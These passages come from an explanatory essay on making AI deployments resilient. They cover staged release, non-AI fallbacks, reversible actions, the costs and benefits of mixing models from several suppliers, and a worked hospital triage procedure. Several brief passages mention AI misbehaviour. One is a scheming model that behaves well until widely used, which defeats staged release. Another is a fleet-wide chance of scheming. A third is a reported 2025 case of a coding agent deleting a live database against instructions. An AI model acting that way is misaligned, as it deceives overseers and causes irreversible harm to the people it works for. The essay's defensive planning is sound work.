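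If staff notice the fault only 10% of the time in each stage, the average is 82%. Staged release therefore protects well against crashes but poorly against faults that nobody measures, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update. It would also fail against a scheming model that behaved well until everyone was using it. Even so, it is cheap, and a company that uses only one model can still do it.

When the new version repairs a serious flaw, the delay leaves some users exposed to that flaw for longer. A developer might then move through the stages in hours instead of weeks, but it should keep the old version ready in case the repair causes a worse problem.

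Fallbacks that use no AI are the most independent option, because a paper form or a simple rule-based program cannot share a language model's flaws. They are usually slower, so an owner has to decide which work must continue. A hospital might keep enough staff to handle emergency referrals by hand and let routine letters wait. Staff also need practice, since people who rarely do a job lose the skill. Ghanem cites the long-standing observation that the more reliable an automatic system is, the less prepared people are to take over from it.

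Making an agent's actions reversible can limit the damage before anyone switches to a fallback. In 2025, an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database even though the company had said nothing should change. The company recovered its data from a snapshot. Ghanem recommends letting AI act at full speed only where people can undo the result in time. He also wants a way to stop the system that doesn't depend on the model, since an attacker who has compromised the model may also have compromised every check that runs on it.

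### Is it better to use only the best model?

Adding models to a deployment usually means adding ones that are worse than the best available. Suppose the best model makes errors on 4% of tasks and four others do so on 8%. Sharing the work equally among all five raises the average error rate to 7.2%, nearly double that of the best model alone. A deployer can avoid most of this loss by giving the best model the ordinary work and using the others only as reserves or where a joint failure would be serious. Reserves that receive no traffic need regular testing, because otherwise they may not work when the first model fails.

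Each added supplier also gives attackers another way to reach the deployer's data. If each supplier has an independent 2% chance a year of a breach that exposes that data, using five suppliers instead of one raises the deployer's yearly risk from 2% to 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵). This matters most when every supplier receives the same confidential records. A deployer can send such records to only one supplier, remove names before using the others, or run an open-weight model on its own computers. These steps reduce the risk but also limit what the other models can do.

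The benefit may also be small, because different brands may share flaws. The strongest models tend to make the most similar errors, so a deployer who picks the two highest scorers may be picking an unusually similar pair. The mixed-fleet model represents shared flaws as a 20% chance that every type schemes, and changing each type's share of the fleet doesn't reduce that chance. If the real chance were higher, mixing would help less.

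These objections don't rule out mixing models, but together they make it a poor default, because mixing always has drawbacks and whether it helps depends on the type of failure and the models involved.

### A procedure for a deployer

Suppose a hospital uses a model to read referral letters and flag patients who need urgent care, and is considering whether to add a second model.

1. Name the failure. "The AI goes wrong" is too vague, because the model could miss an urgent patient, stop working for a day or leak medical records. Each of these may call for a different decision.

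2. Ask whether one survivor is enough to prevent the harm, or one breach is enough to cause it. For missed patients, one survivor is enough if staff read every letter that either model flags. For an outage, one working model is enough if it can handle all the letters. For leaked records, one breach is enough, so a second supplier adds risk. The hospital could reduce that risk by running the second model on its own machines.

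3. Measure joint failure on relevant tasks. The hospital could take letters from 1,000 past patients whom doctors later confirmed as urgent. Suppose the first model misses 40, the second misses 60 and both miss 15. Independence would predict only 2.4 joint misses, but the pair's miss rate is still 1.5%, compared with 4% for the first model alone. The hospital should also test ordinary letters, because two models will raise more false alarms than one. With only 15 joint misses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.5%. The hospital should repeat the test whenever either model changes.

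4. Compare the pair with an improved version of the best single model. The hospital could spend the same money on clearer instructions, further training or more staff to read uncertain cases. If that reduced the first model's misses to 1% without more false alarms, it would be the better choice, because the hospital would have only one model to test and secure. If the misses fell only to 3%, the second model would be worth adding, provided that staff could handle the extra alarms.
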